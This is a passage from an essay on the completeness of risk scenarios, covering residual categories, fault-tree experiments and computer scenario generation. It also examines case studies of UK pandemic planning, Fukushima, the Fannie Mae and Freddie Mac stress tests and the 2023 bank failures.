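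Kaplan and Garrick thought adding a residual category was a little more than a trick, because it replaces an emotional question about the unknown with a question about a probability, which analysts can answer from evidence. They point out that analysts always have one piece of evidence: no event in the category has ever happened, or they would have listed it. They would use Bayes' theorem to work out how strong that evidence is.

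Suppose that dams like the city's have run for a combined 20,000 years without a failure from an unlisted cause. The planners consider three possible annual rates for such failures, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and initially treat them as equally likely. At the highest rate they would have expected 20 failures by now, so they can rule it out. The chance of seeing no failures is about 14 percent at the middle rate and 82 percent at the lowest. Weighting the rates by these chances gives an average of about 1 in 44,000 a year. If the planners had also considered a rate of 1 in a million equally likely, the average would have been about 1 in 85,000. The record rules out high rates, but the estimate still depends largely on what the planners believed about the lower rates at the start.

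The clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts add each unlisted event to the list after it happens. The residual category's record would stay clean even if dams regularly failed in unexpected ways. A better method is to compare past failures with the safety plans in force at the time. If 8 out of 40 failures had causes missing from the plans, there was one unlisted failure for every four listed ones, and planners could give the residual category a quarter of the listed scenarios' combined probability. This method requires old plans and a fair number of failures, so it cannot help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

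The residual category needs a loss as well as a probability, and Kaplan and Garrick do not work one out. If its probability is 1 in 44,000 a year and the event would kill 100 people, it adds about 0.002 deaths a year. If the event would kill 10,000, it adds 0.23, nearly as much as the three original scenarios together. The planners do not know what the event is, so they have no obvious way to choose between these figures.

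An engineer also cannot strengthen a dam against a category called "other". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, object that acknowledging unknown outcomes does not stop them from surprising us. They think analysts should try to move as many possibilities as they can out of the residual category and onto the list. This is mostly right, but a city can make some preparations without knowing the cause of a disaster. Sirens and a marked route to high ground would help whether the water came from a broken gate or a landslide, and keeping a residual category may at least remind the council to pay for them.

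### Why a car fails to start

In practice, analysts often estimate the residual category by intuition. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of how well people do this. They used a fault tree for a car that will not start. It had six main branches, each with examples of specific faults, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Another group did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches. These were the average answers, in percent:

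| Cause | Full tree | Tree with three branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 |
| Starting system | 20 | – |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 |
| Ignition system | 14 | – |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5 | – |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 |

The missing branches accounted for 39 percent of failures in the first group's estimates. The second group should therefore have assigned 47 percent to "all other problems", up from the first group's 8 percent, but assigned only 14. They spread most of the missing failures over the causes still listed. When the researchers removed the other three named branches instead, the estimate for "all other problems" should have been 61 percent but was only 23. Asking people to think about what the tree had left out helped only partly, and experienced car mechanics were also insensitive to the gaps.

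Some people may have reclassified faults instead of forgetting them. For example, someone who saw no branch for the starting system might have counted a broken starter motor as a battery problem. That would make the experiment weaker evidence about memory, but a driver who concluded that the battery causes 43 percent of failures could still replace it needlessly.

The researchers also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Tetlock's experts responded similarly to reading many separate stories about Canada. So the layout of a diagram can affect which danger seems largest, even if it adds no information. If the dam's planners list jammed gates, operator mistakes and power failures separately but cover everything that could happen on the hillsides in one line, they may give the hillsides too little attention.

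The missing branches in the car experiment were common faults that people would have recognised at once, whereas an unlisted cause of a dam failure might be extremely rare, and a small residual category would then be correct. The experiment shows that the feeling of having covered nearly everything is poor evidence of having done so, but it does not show that planners always underestimate what they have left out.

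### Omissions that analysts know about

Four decades later, Garrick (2018), one of the inventors of the residual category, still considered completeness an unsolved problem. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, he told a conference of risk analysts that if he had to name the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stood out most, it would be that the assessments are incomplete.

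He attributed this to choice rather than a lack of imagination. In his view, analysts know how to make more complete assessments but don't, often because regulations do not require them. If he were responsible for a $10 billion nuclear plant, he would want to know how an accident could contaminate the surrounding land, how several reactors on one site could affect one another, how the staff would recover if roads and communications failed, and something about the risk of sabotage and terrorism.

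Garrick could name all of these, so they were not unforeseen. Analysts had left them out to save money or because nobody had asked for them, and a regulator could fix much of this by changing the rules. New rules would not reveal an event that nobody has thought of, but they may be the cheapest way to improve many scenario sets. The dam's planners might begin by asking their geologists what they had mentioned in earlier reports and then dropped.

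### Listing everything that could affect a waste repository

Engineers who plan to bury nuclear waste have an unusually strong reason to look for every danger, because their safety assessments may have to cover up to a million years. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) reviewed 14 assessments from nine countries.

The usual method starts with a list of "features, events and processes", which are the factors that describe the repository and how it could change. The density of the clay packed around a waste canister is a feature, an earthquake is an event, and the flow of groundwater is a process. Experts compile the list in workshops, then screen and check it. Next, they draw a diagram of how the factors affect each other. Groundwater can wash away the clay, for example, and thinner clay lets more water through. Finally,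 they combine different states of the factors into scenarios and calculate how much radioactive material would reach the surface in each.

The first of two completeness problems is whether the list contains every relevant factor. Repeating the workshop with a wider range of experts may help, but Tosoni and colleagues warn that many workshop methods favour consensus over diversity, and a participant may drop an idea to fit in with the group. They conclude that it may be impossible to tell whether something significant is missing.

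The second problem is whether the scenarios cover every combination of the factors on the list. Enough computing power could solve this, at least if each factor has a limited number of states. But even the simplified repository that the review uses to illustrate the method has 12 factors. If each had only three possible states, there would be 531,441 combinations, and simulating just one can take a long time.

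Because full coverage is so hard, analysts in this field aim for what they call comprehensiveness, which means covering enough to judge whether the repository is safe. They disagree about how much is enough. In ten of the 14 assessments, experts wrote a fairly small set of scenarios and argued that it was representative. In the other four, analysts drew large random samples of possible futures from probability distributions and relied on the size of the sample. Neither approach can make up for a factor missing from the original list. If the list leaves out landslides, for example, even a sample of a million futures will not include one.

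Tosoni and colleagues suggest a more definite standard, that the set should cover every scenario in which one of the repository's barriers misses its safety target. Their example is a copper canister under one of six possible loads, from 5 to 60 megapascals. The analysts simulate the heaviest load first and work downwards. At 40 megapascals some of the copper survives, which meets the target. A lighter load never does more damage, so they can skip the remaining three simulations.

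This is a sensible way to save work when the analysts know which direction is more dangerous, but Tosoni and colleagues admit that it may not suit a more complicated network of factors. A reservoir can be dangerous when it is too full or too empty, so the dam's planners could not start at one end and stop at the first safe level. They would also have to make sure that their safety targets covered every route to harm. If the only target were the wall's strength, they would classify a landslide that sent a wave over an undamaged wall as safe.

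### Asking for surprises

Derbyshire and colleagues proposed asking for "surprising" outcomes instead of "plausible" ones to widen the range of scenarios. In the standard workshop method, the group chooses two extreme but still "plausible" outcomes for each important uncertainty. Scenario planners prefer "plausible" to "probable" because they hope it will free people from relying on the past, but Derbyshire and colleagues suspected that most people treat the two words as much the same.

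They tested this online with 264 people who had university degrees. Each participant saw diagrams of what drives house prices and deaths from Covid-19, along with a recent figure for each, such as the median British house price of £264,244 in August 2021. They then gave a high and a low value for a later month. The researchers asked some for surprising values, some for plausible ones and some for probable ones. These were the average gaps between the high and low house prices, for people who saw a simple diagram and those who saw a more complex one:

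| Word in the question | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |

Asking for surprises roughly doubled the range. "Plausible" gave a slightly wider range than "probable" for house prices, but the researchers could not reliably distinguish the two for deaths. "Surprising" also gave a wider range for deaths overall, but this result is less solid because a few huge answers strongly affected the average, and among people who saw the complex diagram, the surprising range was slightly narrower than the plausible one.

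Workshops could easily try this change. But the participants were not experts and worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real group might argue for days. The researchers also measured the width of the ranges, and a wider range is not necessarily better. Most importantly, they told participants which quantity to think about. Planners asked for a surprising flood might imagine one twice as large as before, which could be very useful, but they would still be thinking about floods, and the experiment did not test whether the word "surprising" would make anyone think of the hillside.

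### Generating scenarios by computer

A computer can search far more futures than people can discuss in a workshop. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe Polyscene, a program that starts from a model of a subject and finds every outcome the model can reach within a set number of events. The analyst writes down the actors, their goals, and what each can do under what conditions. The program then returns one scenario for each distinct outcome. It doesn't rank the scenarios by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar futures.

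In one test, the team used a database of world events to model relations between six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair may or may not be at war, so there are $2^{15}$, or 32,768, possible combinations. With a limit of five events, the program could reach eight outcomes, and five of the 15 pairs went to war in at least one of them. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and each appeared in at least one of the eight outcomes.

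If each war involved one pair, someone who picked five pairs at random would have included all three only about 2 percent of the time. But nobody who followed the news in 2021 would have picked at random, so a list from a few diplomats would be a fairer comparison. The team also built its model after the wars had happened. Starting from 2021 data keeps later events out of the starting position, but the modellers still knew about those events when they decided which actions a country could take.

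In the second test, on shipping routes, the program found the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in December 2023, but it missed the production stops that followed in January 2024.

Polyscene is complete in the limited sense that it includes every outcome the model's rules allow within a set number of steps. This removes one weakness of workshops, where a group may overlook a combination of factors it has already discussed. Polyscene can still miss outcomes if the model is incomplete. If the analyst leaves landslides out of the model, the program will search every combination of gates, floods and earthquakes and never produce a landslide. A search that stops at five steps will also miss a disaster that takes six.

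### A gap in the Federal Reserve's scenarios

Analysts can check a scenario set rather than only enlarge it if they have a second source of information about the future. Central banks often have one. Their staff write economic scenarios without assigning probabilities, and other forecasters produce probability distributions for economic growth with no story to explain them. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) combine the two to look for gaps.

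They treat each scenario as a spread of possible growth rates around its central figure. They then look for the weighted mixture of scenarios that comes closest to the independent distribution, which they call the reference:

$$f(y) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} \alpha_j\, p_j(y)$$

Here $y$ is economic growth, $p_j$ is the distribution for scenario $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. Scenario 0 is the staff's main forecast, and the weights add up to 1. If even the best mixture fits the reference badly, the set does not cover all the outcomes that the other forecasters consider possible.

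Adrian and colleagues applied this to the scenarios that the Federal Reserve Board's staff wrote in December 2007, when the American recession began. The main forecast was 1.3 percent growth in 2008. In the worst scenario, a credit crunch, the economy shrank by 0.4 percent. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who were in daily contact with financial markets, were more worried. After some conversion, their estimates imply a 25 percent chance that the economy would shrink. The best mixture of the Board's scenarios left about 31 percent of the New York distribution uncovered, mostly because the scenarios were not severe enough. For December 2018, a much calmer month, the Board's scenarios left only 4 percent of a New York Fed distribution uncovered.

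In 2007, the method would have given a useful warning only to someone who had chosen the right reference. The credit crunch received a weight of 24 percent with the New York reference but about 1 percent with a survey of professional forecasters, which put the chance of a shrinking economy at 7 percent. Measured against the survey, the same scenarios left about 25 percent uncovered on the optimistic side, so staff who relied on it would have concluded that they needed a more optimistic scenario.

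A good fit can also mislead. The 2018 scenarios covered 96 percent of the distribution for growth, but only 80 percent when Adrian and colleagues considered growth and inflation together. A set may therefore look almost complete until someone measures another variable. Adrian and colleagues warn that a small gap shows only that the numbers fit, not that the scenarios cover the important causes. A scenario about a larger fall in house prices received a weight of under 1 percent in 2007 with either reference because its growth figure was too close to the main forecast to improve the fit, not because housing was unimportant.

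The weights can be read as the probabilities of the scenarios only if the scenarios and the reference all come from the same model, the scenarios do not overlap, and the set is already complete, so that it covers every possibility.

When the method reveals a gap, the staff can add a backstop scenario to cover it and recalculate the weights. If they choose the backstop only to improve the fit, it will be much like a residual category with a better estimate of its size. They will know that the set lacked a severe recession, but they would still have to work out a cause, such as a run on banks, before officials could prepare for it. The method also needs a reference distribution that somebody has reason to trust. Economists can base one on decades of growth data, but no comparable distribution exists for events without precedent.

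### Moving events from unimagined to imagined

Carpenter and colleagues address that harder case in *Dark Speculation*. They argue that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI is that analysts' list of possible events is still incomplete. In their model, an event moves from unimagined to imagined when someone writes it into a scenario, and only then can anyone estimate its probability and cost.

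The effect is easy to see at the dam. In simplified notation, the average yearly loss is

$$L = L_{\text{observed}} + L_{\text{imagined}} + L_{\text{unimagined}}$$

and the planners can estimate only the first two terms. Before anyone thinks of the landslide, the true figure is 1.3 deaths a year and their estimate is 0.3. Once they add it, the estimate rises to 1.3, although the hillside is no more dangerous than before. A council that compares the two annual reports might think that the dam has deteriorated. A rising estimate can be a sign that the planners are doing their job.

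Carpenter and colleagues propose repeating the process and working on several kinds of risk in parallel. Once the separate teams of writers and underwriters have finished, decision-makers combine the results into summary figures, and the writers start again.

The model makes other strong assumptions besides the one that nobody ever forgets an imagined event. It treats losses as a Lévy process. In the standard form of such a process, disasters arrive at random, and what happens in one period does not change the chances in the next. Real disasters often do change them, as when Congress tightened the rules on chemical plants after the leak at Bhopal, or when a failed bank brings down others. The underwriters must also be able to produce a meaningful figure for an event that has never happened, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt is possible. If they price the landslide at almost nothing, the city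 may be as unprepared as if nobody had imagined it.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the model cannot show how many events remain unimagined. A team that has written 50 scenarios does not know whether 5 or 500 are missing. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove this deep ambiguity.

Independent teams could partly check whether a list of dangers is complete by using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team lists 20 dangers and another lists 15, with 12 on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80 percent. If it found the same share of all dangers, there are 25 in total. The two teams have found 23 between them, so two are missing. Software engineers have used this calculation to estimate how many errors remain in a program. But it assumes that every danger is equally easy to think of. Both teams will list the obvious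 ones and may both miss the obscure ones, so the true number missing is probably higher. The calculation is therefore most useful as a warning that lists are incomplete. If the two lists had only three dangers in common, it would give a total of 100, and neither list could be called nearly complete.

### When to stop adding scenarios

An organisation could keep adding scenarios, but each one takes time to write and analyse and leaves less attention for the others. Long lists can also distort judgement, as Tetlock found with the foxes. Under maximin, a single far-fetched disaster can determine the decision. American officials abandoned compulsory worst-case analysis in 1986 partly because the speculation had no natural stopping point.

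One way to limit the search for new scenarios is to estimate what it is worth. Suppose a survey of the hills around the reservoir would cost $500,000 and has a 1 in 50 chance of finding an unstable slope like the one above. Making the slope safe would cost the city $20 million and save an average of one life a year. The city values each life at $10 million, so the benefit over 20 years would be $200 million and the net gain $180 million. A 1 in 50 chance of that gain is worth $3.6 million, about seven times the price of the survey. By contrast, a disaster that would kill 10,000 people but has an annual chance of 1 in a billion costs an average of $100 a year at the same value per life, which is too little to justify a day of an engineer's time.

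This calculation needs probabilities, including one for what the survey will find. Planners without them can instead ask whether a new scenario would call for a different response. If a runaway barge broke the gate they already expect to fail, the flood would cover the same streets and residents would leave by the same roads. The barge adds little to an evacuation plan, though it might matter a great deal to the gate's designers. The landslide does change the plan, because the wave would arrive within minutes and the instruments on the wall would give no warning.

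A fairly short list of scenarios may be complete enough for some decisions. Planners deciding where to put a city's flood sirens need to cover only the ways water can reach the city, which are limited even if the causes are endless. It's much harder to know that a list is long enough when the decision is whether to build a dam at all, since any cause of failure could matter. Planners might reasonably stop adding scenarios when several new ones in a row haven't changed the plan. Before they stop, they should bring in someone from outside the group, because people with the same training may keep producing variations on the same few events.

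## How prescribed scenarios fared in real crises

Planners have to judge whether their scenarios are good enough before they know what will happen. After a disaster, investigators can compare the scenarios with the event, and they usually find one or more of four failures. At a dam above a city, for example, the planners might have left a landslide off their list. They might have listed a flood but assumed far too little water. They might have chosen the right flood but miscalculated how much water the gates could release. Or a geologist might have warned them about the hillside without anyone acting on the warning.

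Most real cases combine several failures, and each failure needs a different remedy. Searching more widely for dangers does not help a city that already has the geologist's letter, and planning for a more severe flood will not correct a mistake in the engineers' model of the gates.

### British planning for a pandemic

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, an official told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3 percent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. The official Covid-19 inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concludes that the United Kingdom prepared for the wrong pandemic.

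Officials described each type of danger with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meant to be severe but plausible. For infectious diseases they had only two:

| Assessment | Deaths from an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom. The planners had imagined an influenza pandemic several times deadlier than that, but their 2019 scenario for any other new disease assumed about one-thousandth as many deaths as Covid-19 caused. Hallett treats this mainly as a missing scenario, since the set contained no pandemic other than influenza. One could also say that the set included the danger but understated its severity.

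The figure of 200 deaths had a weak basis. Officials took it from the 2002–2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called a new outbreak likely but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The assessments still gave a number, which is close to a documented case of the illusion of quantifiability. Hallett concludes that using SARS as the only model implied to planners that a new disease other than influenza would not spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

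A coronavirus scenario alone would not have fixed the planning. The influenza scenario assumed that nobody would slow the spread, so officials prepared to cope with mass illness and death instead of preventing them. Hancock called this a failure of doctrine. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed, but thought the country also needed a plan in case everything else failed. The scenario for smaller outbreaks did assume that officials would trace the contacts of infected people, but nobody considered what tracing would require in a pandemic, a gap that a severe influenza pandemic would also have exposed.

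Some people had noticed these weaknesses. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, reported unease that people might mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that the risk assessment did too little to guide prevention, and he repeated the point to officials twice the next year. The assessments also repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The government could not produce the plan for the inquiry, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed.

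Katharine Hammond, who ran the office responsible for the assessments, replied that nobody could plan for everything. Her office relied on building general capabilities and adapting them quickly, and it had too few staff to write many pandemic scenarios. Other witnesses called Covid-19 a black swan. Hallett rejects this because SARS and a later coronavirus disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She wrote that with hindsight, and she accepts that experts across the Western world had ranked influenza highest. But planners needed only one scenario in which a new disease other than influenza spread as widely as influenza, which would not have required them to predict a coronavirus.

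The government has since changed its method. In 2021 an external review of the assessment by the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using several scenarios for each risk and relying less on likelihood to set priorities. The 2022 edition contains more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. Hallett welcomed this but considered the work unfinished. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include moving away from single worst-case scenarios. All four UK governments had responded to Hallett's report by January 2025, according to the Inquiry's *About this module*.

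Mengesha and colleagues add that in 2026 the government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team challenge the results. But they note that the risk assessment leaves out emerging dangers that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The earthquake at the dam, at exactly 1 in 100,000, would be on the borderline, and a slightly lower estimate could exclude it.

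### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The water flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, the cooling systems lost power, and fuel melted in three reactors. The four worst-hit reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had revised its estimate of the highest wave several times:

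| Date | Height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 metres | A wave at a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile in 1960 |
| 2002 | 5.7 metres | An engineering society's method, based on past earthquakes near Japan |
| 2008, internal | Up to 15.7 metres | A large earthquake in a part of the offshore trench with no record of one |
| 2009 | 6.1 metres | The 2002 method with newer data |
| 11 March 2011 | About 14 to 15 metres | The actual tsunami |

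The scenarios always included a tsunami, but the official one was too mild. The 1966 figure treated the worst event on record as the worst possible, and it rested on only a few years of observations at one port. In 2002 government seismologists warned that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and by 2008 TEPCO's staff had calculated what that would mean for the plant. Managers asked the engineering society to study the assumption instead of starting to build defences, and in the meantime they kept the official estimate near 6 metres.

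In 2012, the investigation commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. They could see that they had no protection against this without knowing how likely it was.

The managers' defenders argue that the 15.7-metre estimate rested on an assumption that other experts disputed. The actual earthquake was also much larger than the one in the calculation. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable for failing to make TEPCO act, partly because a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the 2011 wave. One judge dissented, arguing that the company could also have made its buildings watertight. That seems the stronger point about planning, because watertight doors and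 a generator on higher ground would have helped against waves of many heights and directions, while the design of a wall depends heavily on the exact height.

The Onagawa nuclear power station, owned by another company, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and met a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its first designers had expected a wave of only about 3 metres but built the plant on ground nearly 15 metres high. Although the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, the main buildings stayed above the water and the plant shut down safely. Its original scenario was as mild as Fukushima's, but its builders had left a much larger margin for error.

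### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies, created by Congress, that buy or guarantee mortgages. By June 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. A federal agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, had spent almost a decade designing a stress test to set how much capital they needed. When the test came into force in 2002, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that it applied. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion of public money.

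*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, is the most careful study of what went wrong. It distinguishes two failures that other studies might have treated as one.

The house-price scenario was too mild. Congress had told the agency to base its estimate of losses on the worst regional experience it could find, and the agency chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It then assumed that house prices nationwide would move as they had in that part of the country over the following decade. Prices fell 11 percent from their peak in the scenario, but about 18 percent in the real crisis. The scenario also began with two and a half years of slightly rising prices. Mortgages are especially likely to default in their first few years, so many loans had passed their riskiest period before the worst part of the scenario began.

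The loss model was wrong too. The agency had estimated it from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, even as lenders changed their practices. In the older data, someone who borrowed more than 90 percent of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008 the ratio was 16. When Frame and colleagues gave the old model the actual path of house prices, it still predicted that only about 0.5 percent of loans would default over two years. The real figure was about 2 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008, so even an accurate house-price scenario would not have corrected the error.

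They then reran the test with different combinations of model and scenario. The table gives the date when projected losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages first exceeded the legal minimum capital for guaranteed loans, 0.45 percent of their value:

| Loss model | Agency's house-price scenario | Actual fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
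| Updated, with more information about borrowers and local conditions | Late 2007 | Late 2006 |

Correcting either failure alone would have given the agency about nine months' more warning, and correcting both, almost two years. These mortgages made up only about three-quarters of the companies' business, so the exact dates could have differed in a full test.

Even the best version shows the companies in good health until late 2006, because the test ignored future loans. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised the agency in 2002 to leave out future business, since any assumption about it would be speculative. That concern was reasonable, but leaving out future business amounted to assuming that the companies would take on no new risks.

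The agency also had to publish the whole test, and it printed every scenario and parameter in the government's official journal. Frame and colleagues suggest this may have discouraged it from changing the test. The case supports Barr's warning that a published test can become outdated, though it doesn't show that publication was the cause.

They judge the agency less harshly than its results might suggest. Credit-rating firms also failed to expect such a large fall in house prices, and a test severe enough to rule out any failure could cost more than it was worth. An earlier warning might also have done harm, because the companies would probably have had to cut back or raise their fees, making mortgages harder to get as the market declined.

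### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, Signature Bank two days later and First Republic on 1 May. None of them had taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. The test applies to parent holding companies, which Signature and First Republic did not have. Silicon Valley Bank had passed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021, but a transition period meant its first test was not due until 2024, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. A better scenario could have flagged these banks only if the rules had also covered them.

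The scenario would not have helped much in any case. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited cash, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In the main recession of the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022), short-term rates stay near zero and the yield on ten-year government bonds falls to 0.75 percent. At that yield, a new ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year would gain about 7 percent in value. At a yield of 4 percent, roughly the level in early March 2023, it would lose about 20 percent. The scenario would therefore have shown gains on the bonds that were the bank's greatest weakness.

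The 2022 test did include some increases in interest rates. The extra shock for banks with large trading businesses included a rise in government bond yields, but it covered only their trading and similar positions. The baseline scenario, which followed ordinary forecasts, had the ten-year yield rising gradually to about 2.5 percent by early 2025. The actual yield passed that level in the spring of 2022. The American Bankers Association pointed out that some financial conditions were already tighter than in the severe scenario, where mortgage rates peaked at 3.8 percent.

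Officials had once tested a rise in interest rates close to the one that later occurred, but they dropped it from later scenarios. *The looming disaster the Fed's stress tests miss*, a 2012 Fortune article, complained that no scenario included interest rates that were high by historical standards. One scenario did include a long-term rate of 4 percent when the actual ten-year yield was about 1.6 percent, a rise about as large as the one that hurt Silicon Valley Bank ten years later. But apart from the tests of 2013 and 2015, the scenarios almost always combined a recession with falling inflation and falling short-term rates, according to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023). The former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers said on Bloomberg Television, as BNN Bloomberg reported, that he could not see how anyone in the spring of 2022 could have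 thought the main risk was anything but a spike in rates. His criticism is persuasive, since inflation was already above 8 percent when the Federal Reserve published its scenario.

A test with rising rates might still have missed the problem. The Federal Reserve's test measures capital, and accounting rules allow a bank to ignore losses on bonds that it intends to hold until they mature. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses were on such bonds, and they became urgent only when depositors wanted their money back. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March alone, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, for a total of about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. A test would have needed a rise in rates, a loss model that counted the unsold bonds, and a run by depositors to catch this.

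The bank had other warnings. It had exceeded its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. When it exceeded them again in 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which made the risk look smaller, and removed contracts that would have protected the bank against rising rates. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals. Managers were too slow to arrange extra funding, and they switched to less cautious assumptions in the tests.

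The Federal Reserve's supervisors were slow as well. They had 31 unresolved findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed. They had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to make the bank fix its problems, but had not yet delivered it. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* reports that senior officials' 2021 review of risks across the banking system did not include interest rates or liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals, among the top risks. By February 2023, staff were citing the bank in a briefing as an example of one with significant problems.

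The main failure at this bank was that managers and supervisors did not act on warnings. In his letter introducing the Federal Reserve's (2023) review, Barr called the collapse a "textbook case of mismanagement". The economist Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that anyone could have seen the bank's condition from its public reports, without a stress test. He and the Federal Reserve disagree about whether looser rules were also to blame. The Federal Reserve estimates that under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and 17 percent short by February. Those shortfalls might have forced managers to act sooner, but meeting the older requirement would not by itself have covered a run on 85 percent of the bank's deposits.

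Since then, officials have tried a wider range of scenarios without using them to set capital requirements. The 2024 exercise included two market shocks with different interest rate movements, and in both, the five hedge funds that owed each large trading bank the most failed at once, according to JD Supra's *Stress Test Results Keep Risk Management Capabilities in Focus*.

### The American bank test of 2009

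The best-known success is the first American bank stress test. The Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced it in February 2009, and officials published the results on 7 May. Ten banks had to raise a total of $75 billion, and only GMAC, a car-finance company, needed public money to do so.

The scenario was not especially severe. It assumed that unemployment would average 8.9 percent in 2009 and 10.3 percent in 2010, and that house prices would fall 22 percent in the first year. The day after officials published the results, the government announced that unemployment had already reached 8.9 percent in April. Unemployment went on to average 9.3 percent in 2009, worse than in the scenario, and 9.6 percent in 2010, better than in the scenario. House prices fell much less than 22 percent in 2009.

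Cautious estimates of losses made up for some of this. Officials assumed that the banks would lose about 9 percent on their loans over two years, more than American banks had lost in the worst years of the 1930s. Total losses in the test came to about $600 billion. By contrast, the agency that tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had combined a mild scenario with a model that underestimated defaults.

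Frame and colleagues write that the 2009 test was widely seen as credible and as having reduced uncertainty about the banks. Like Barr, they credit the Treasury's promise of capital for any bank that could not raise its own. Officials could be honest about weak banks because they had a way to rescue them. Without that promise, publishing a large shortfall could have started a run.

Investors' behaviour gives some independent evidence that the test provided new information. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied bank share prices around the announcements. They found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares fell further at banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors had expected. This is better evidence than the general recovery in share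 prices, which had begun two months before the results.

European officials published a similar test of 91 banks in July 2010. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. The two largest Irish banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Comparing the European and American tests suggests that publishing results does not create confidence by itself. But the European test also used milder assumptions about government debt and covered many countries with different regulators, and some of those countries could not afford to rescue their banks. The comparison therefore can't show which difference mattered most.

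### Plans that helped in a different disaster

Defenders of scenarios often argue that preparing for one disaster helps with others. Shell's managers, for example, did not need to know the exact oil price to benefit from thinking about a shortage. A few other cases are better documented.

British officials had drafted a law giving the government emergency powers in an influenza pandemic. They used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. Planning for the influenza scenario had not led officials to set up a system for testing and tracing, but lawyers could adapt the draft law quickly because many of its powers were also useful against Covid-19. These powers included allowing retired doctors and nurses to return to work and simplifying the registration of deaths.

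A shortage of approved tests slowed South Korea's response to its 2015 MERS outbreak, which had 186 cases. The country then changed its rules so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases. Covid-19 was not a very different threat, since both diseases are caused by coronaviruses. But MERS had spread mostly inside hospitals, while Covid-19 spread everywhere, and faster test approval suited both.

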